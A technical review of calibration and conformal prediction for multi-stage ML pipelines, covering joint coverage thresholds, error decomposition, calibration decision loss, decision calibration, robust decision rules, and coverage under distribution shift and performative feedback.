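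Even if the figures are read as acceptance rates, they don't fit the theorem. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage should average between 90.0% and 90.1%, but PASC's was 96.4%. Tied scores could explain the excess, since PASC got the same result for the 95% and 90% targets, but they can't explain why it fell short of the 80% target.

The test sentences were probably harder than the calibration sentences. With a 90% target, the first stage passed 86.0% of the test sentences, but it passed 90.2% on average when Kotte shuffled the two sets together. Nearly all of the shortfall in the 86.5% for separate thresholds comes from this first stage, so it is not evidence that errors compound. Errors did compound in a simulation with six artificial stages, where separate thresholds covered about 53% of cases (0.9⁶) and PASC stayed near its target.

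Kotte also applied the thresholds fitted on news to tweets and Wikipedia text. Separate thresholds passed 64.8% and 59.0% of the outputs, while PASC passed all of them. This looks more like a weakness than the robustness Kotte claims, because PASC is supposed to decide which outputs to accept, and it accepted every output on text unlike its calibration data.

The cause may be the shared threshold, which puts scores from different models on one scale. Many of the last stage's nonconformity scores were near 0.77. If the shared threshold is 0.77, the first stage passes any tag with a probability of at least 0.23. The guarantee still holds, but the threshold hardly restricts the first stage. A developer could avoid this by first using a separate set of examples to convert each stage's scores to ranks.

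### Tracing an error to its stage

A joint guarantee doesn't identify which model to retrain. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, split the error of a two-stage pipeline into parts. The upstream model predicts an intermediate quantity, such as the demand for new cars, and the downstream model uses it to predict the final one, such as the price of used cars. Once the true values are known, the developer computes

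- the downstream error, which is how far off the final prediction would have been with the true intermediate value;
- the upstream contribution, which is the absolute difference between the downstream error and the actual error.

Suppose the actual price index is 100. The downstream model predicted 110, but would have predicted 103 given the true demand. Of the total error of 10, the downstream model contributes 3 and the upstream error contributes 7.

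The prediction's error is at most the sum of the upstream contribution and the downstream error. The method finds a threshold for each, so that the upstream contribution exceeds its threshold in at most a share c of cases and the downstream error exceeds its threshold in at most a share d. An interval that extends by the sum of the two thresholds on either side of the prediction therefore contains the true value in at least a share 1 − c − d of cases.

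A further version shrinks the two values by weights between 0 and 1 and uses more held-out data to test which weights still give enough coverage. If no weights do, the program outputs no interval, a sign that the pipeline may need retraining.

The split can assign an error to the wrong stage. If the correct value is 100, and the downstream model predicted 93 from the estimated demand but would have predicted 107 from the true demand, it is off by 7 either way. The upstream contribution therefore comes out as zero, even though the upstream error moved the prediction by 14.

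Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive version on monthly data from the US car market, with a coverage target of 80%. It adjusted quickly when used-car prices jumped in 2020. Its intervals averaged 19.0 in width, compared with 15.7, 18.5 and 15.7 for three other adaptive methods, so its better coverage may come partly from wider intervals. When a change affected the whole pipeline instead of one stage, all the methods performed similarly.

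### The best rule that uses only the score

A set or an interval limits how often the pipeline is wrong, but a module that must brake or drive on also needs a rule for choosing. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the classical result that, if a score is calibrated, no rule that uses only the score has a higher expected payoff than treating the score as the true probability and choosing the action that would be best if it were.

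To see why, take all the cases with the same score s. A rule that uses only the score must choose the same action a for all of them. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff if the event occurs and u(a, 0) the payoff if it doesn't. Because the score is calibrated, the event occurs in a share s of these cases, so the average payoff is

s × u(a, 1) + (1 − s) × u(a, 0)

The module maximizes exactly this quantity when it uses s as the probability, so its choice is the best one for each score and therefore the best overall.

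Conversely, if acting on the score is the best rule for every possible set of actions and payoffs, the score must be calibrated. This can be proved with a single decision in which the action is to report a number and the payoff is 1 minus its Brier score. If the event occurs in a share r of the cases scored s, reporting r gives the highest average payoff, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Reporting s instead lowers the average payoff by (s − r)², so s is the best report only if it equals r.

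The result covers only rules that use the score alone, so a car that can also detect rain may do better.

### Measuring the payoff lost

If a score isn't calibrated, the best rule that uses it is to replace each s with the true rate r and then act on r. The payoff lost by acting on s instead is a natural measure of miscalibration. Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that

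ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

These bounds are far apart. Both scores in the table are off by 0.05 everywhere, so they have the same ECE, but the CDL is at least 38 times as high in the top row.

| Score | True rate | ECE | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 | Score minus 0.05 | 0.05 | at most 0.0026 |

In the top row, suppose the module earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the event will occur. At a score of 0.5, both guesses look equally good, so it may always guess "no" and be right 45% of the time instead of 55%. In the bottom row, a given threshold affects only the few cases whose scores are just above it. Those cases are close calls, so the wrong action is only slightly worse than the right one.

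As the braking example showed, ECE can also rank two errors in the wrong order for a particular module, because the threshold determines which error does harm.

| Score | True rate | Gap | Effect with a threshold of 0.02 | Effect with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | None | Acts when it should not |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Fails to act when it should | None |

The smaller gap is the harmful one for the braking car, whose threshold is close to 0.02, and the larger gap for an agent that needs 90% certainty before it deletes files. A developer who knows how harmful each kind of error is should therefore measure the loss for the specific decision instead of relying on ECE or a worst case over all decisions.

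A small CDL can also mean a large loss, because CDL is defined for payoffs between 0 and 1. If failing to brake has a loss of 50 and braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1, a CDL of 0.01 allows an expected loss of up to 0.5 per decision.

### Tiny errors and finite data

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example of how a small calibration error can lead to bad decisions. A forecaster states a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, and it never rains on those days. On the other days the forecast is 49.99%, and it always rains. Changing every forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them all 50%, which is calibrated because it rains on half of all days. But someone who uses the original forecasts and carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

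The proposed repair is to add random noise to each score before acting on it. If the scores are within an average distance ε of calibrated ones, the noise reduces both ECE and CDL to at most a constant times √ε. In general, no method that adjusts each score separately can guarantee a better rate. In the example, enough noise makes the umbrella choice almost random, so the choice is right on about half of days instead of never. Swapping the two forecasts would have made it right every day. Noise can therefore lower CDL while destroying useful information, because CDL compares the noisy scores only with corrected versions of themselves.

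A developer also needs to estimate CDL from data. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, in general, no fixed number of examples is enough for even a rough estimate. If nearly every case has its own score, each score comes with a single outcome, and the developer can't tell whether an outcome of 1 reflects a true rate of 1 or of 0.5.

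The problem becomes manageable if the comparison includes only monotone corrections, which never reverse the order of two scores. It remains impossible if the comparison instead includes all corrections that change gradually with the score.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression produces one set of corrected scores that does nearly as well as the best monotone correction for every bounded decision at once. They prove similar guarantees for dividing the scores into bins with equal numbers of cases. They don't test these results in experiments, but the proofs give a good reason to use isotonic regression when several modules share a score and penalize errors differently. The guarantee doesn't cover corrections that reverse the order of the scores, such as the swap that fixes the umbrella forecasts.

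### Calibrating only for the decision

Full calibration is much harder with many classes, because the score is then a list of probabilities, and every distinct list needs enough cases to check it. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore proposed decision calibration, which ignores errors that make no difference to the decisions in question. For a chosen set of loss functions and the decision rules that go with them, it requires that

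average loss computed from the scores = average loss that occurs

A module with one of these loss functions can then predict its average loss before the outcomes are known, and it can't reduce that loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. When the number of possible actions is limited, the data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. Zhao and colleagues report that their recalibration method led to better decisions than existing methods on skin lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

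Their framework also shows that a weaker check, of only the winning class's score, is enough for a module that either accepts the top label or answers "I don't know" at a fixed penalty.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that needs only one check per action. Among the cases where the score leads to a given action, the average score must equal the observed rate. The braking car needs one check for scores above the threshold and one for scores below it. Suppose half of the cases above the threshold score 0.99 and half score 0.61, and an obstacle is present in 80% of each group. The average score is 0.80, so the scores pass the check even though each one is off by 0.19.

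These checks can also miss errors that lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a module acts on cases that score above 0.5. Half of those cases score 0.8 and have a true rate of 0.4, while the other half score 0.6 and have a true rate of 1. The average score and the average true rate are both 0.7, so the scores pass, but the module should not act on the cases scored 0.8 because their true rate is below the threshold.

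Even so, Kiyani and colleagues prove that acting on the scores has the best worst-case expected payoff when we know only that the checks succeed. Let V be the expected payoff computed from the scores. Because the averages match for each action, acting on the scores yields V whatever the true rates are. The checks would also succeed if the scores were exactly right, and any other rule would then yield at most V, so no other rule can guarantee more.

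### Robust rules for partly calibrated scores

If the scores don't pass these checks, a cautious module can use a weaker property that they do satisfy. It applies the decision rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all sets of true rates consistent with that property. For example, if a developer has checked only that the average score in each bin matches the observed rate, the robust rule replaces each score with its bin's average.

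Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on two public datasets. In one, the module used a forecast of daily bicycle rentals to choose among three levels of capacity. In the other, it used a forecast of California house values to choose among three levels of investment. Training made the forecasting network's errors approximately uncorrelated with its forecasts, and the robust rule relied only on this property. For each rule, the researchers then constructed the outcomes that gave the lowest payoff while remaining consistent with this property.

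| Test conditions | Bicycles, acting on the forecast | Bicycles, robust rule | Housing, acting on the forecast | Housing, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the calibration data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for acting on the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Compared with acting on the forecast, the robust rule has a payoff 2% to 4% lower in ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% higher in the conditions that are worst for acting on the forecast. If these were the only two possibilities, the bad conditions would have to occur more than 37% of the time for bicycles, or 45% for housing, for the robust rule to have the higher average payoff. The rule therefore suits a decision-maker who needs protection against the worst case. Because the researchers constructed the bad conditions, the experiment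 doesn't show how often similar ones occur.

### Choosing the more confident of two systems

A module sometimes receives scores from several systems and has to choose among their outputs. Jeon, Jordan and Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence*, studied this with nine speech recognizers that Apple had used for Siri. For each of the 502 combinations of two or more recognizers, a program chose the transcript with the highest average word confidence.

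With raw scores, the program made more word errors than the best single recognizer in 392 of 502 combinations (78.1%). After the researchers calibrated each recognizer's scores, it made fewer errors than the best single recognizer in all 502. The gains were sometimes small. For one pair, the better recognizer had a word error rate of 6.84% alone, while choosing by confidence gave 7.24% with raw scores and 6.80% with calibrated ones. In one combination of five recognizers, raw scores gave a lower error rate than calibrated ones (4.39% against 4.63%). The combinations overlap heavily, so they are not 502 independent tests.

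Jeon and colleagues prove that if the scores are true probabilities, choosing the highest score can't do worse than the best single system. The expected accuracy of the choice is the average of the highest score, which is at least as high as the average of any one system's scores.

Calibrating each system separately isn't enough for this proof. Suppose system A always reports 0.7, while system B reports 0.8 on half the cases and 0.4 on the rest. Both are calibrated, but A is always right when B reports 0.8 and right 40% of the time when B reports 0.4. The program chooses B when B reports 0.8, with an accuracy of 80%, and A when B reports 0.4, with an accuracy of 40%. Its overall accuracy is 60%, worse than the 70% from always using A. The proof requires each score to be accurate given the other scores, which is a stronger condition than each system being calibrated on its own.

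### When new cases stop resembling the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and a change in the inputs is enough to break this assumption. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a recalibration map on ordinary text and then converted the text to capital letters. The base model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the ECE to 0.169, while a map fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. The old map therefore gave 63% of the improvement from refitting, but only 38% for a fine-tuned model.

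Frequent refitting isn't a complete solution either. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, found that recalibrating on fresh data made the probabilities worse in a third of 48 trials, often because the average error in the fresh data differed from the next day's. An operator can't measure that difference until the next day is over, so the study recommends testing a recalibration schedule on several past periods before using it.

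Updating a module changes its scores even if the outside world stays the same. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* describes how to keep downstream modules' thresholds valid. Developers use harmless examples to map each new release's raw scores to a fixed scale of false-positive rates. A downstream module can then keep blocking at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising an alert at 1% and escalating at 10%. This preserves the false-positive rates, but the new release may catch more or fewer harmful cases, so the probability that an alert is correct can still change.

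Updating one stage of a pipeline also changes the input to later stages. A developer who replaced the name finder in Kotte's pipeline, for example, would have to rerun every later stage on the calibration sentences and compute a new joint threshold.

The hardest case is a system whose own actions change the data. For example, a bank that lowers its credit threshold lends to new people, and having a loan changes their chance of default. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examine whether conformal prediction can work once retraining such a system on the data it produces no longer changes it.

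L measures how much the data change when the model changes. In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes the chance of default by 0.25 and the density never exceeds 2, L is 0.5. When L is below 1, coverage is achievable, but the amount of data needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − L)².

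| L | Data needed, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times |

When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every such system and also guarantee that its sets will ever exclude a label. The proof compares a world where the event always happens slightly more often than the model predicts with one where it always happens slightly less often. A forecast of 50% might lead to a rate of 51% in the first world and 49% in the second. Repeated retraining pushes the forecast up to 99% in the first and down to 1% in the second. But for any given forecast, the rates in the two worlds differ by at most two percentage points, and for any fixed amount of data, the difference can be made too small to detect.

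For L below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend retraining until the model is nearly stable, freezing it, and only then collecting fresh calibration data. If the model is within a distance ε of the stable one, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − α − Lε. With a 90% target, an L of 0.5 and an ε of 0.04, coverage is at least 88%. The guarantee doesn't apply before the system settles.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses that period by recalibrating in steps while keeping the risk within a limit throughout. The paper tests this on credit default predictions.

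Mahrous and Di Pietro's worst-case results treat L as known. The operator of a spam filter would have to estimate it, for instance by running different versions of the filter and measuring how senders change their messages in response.
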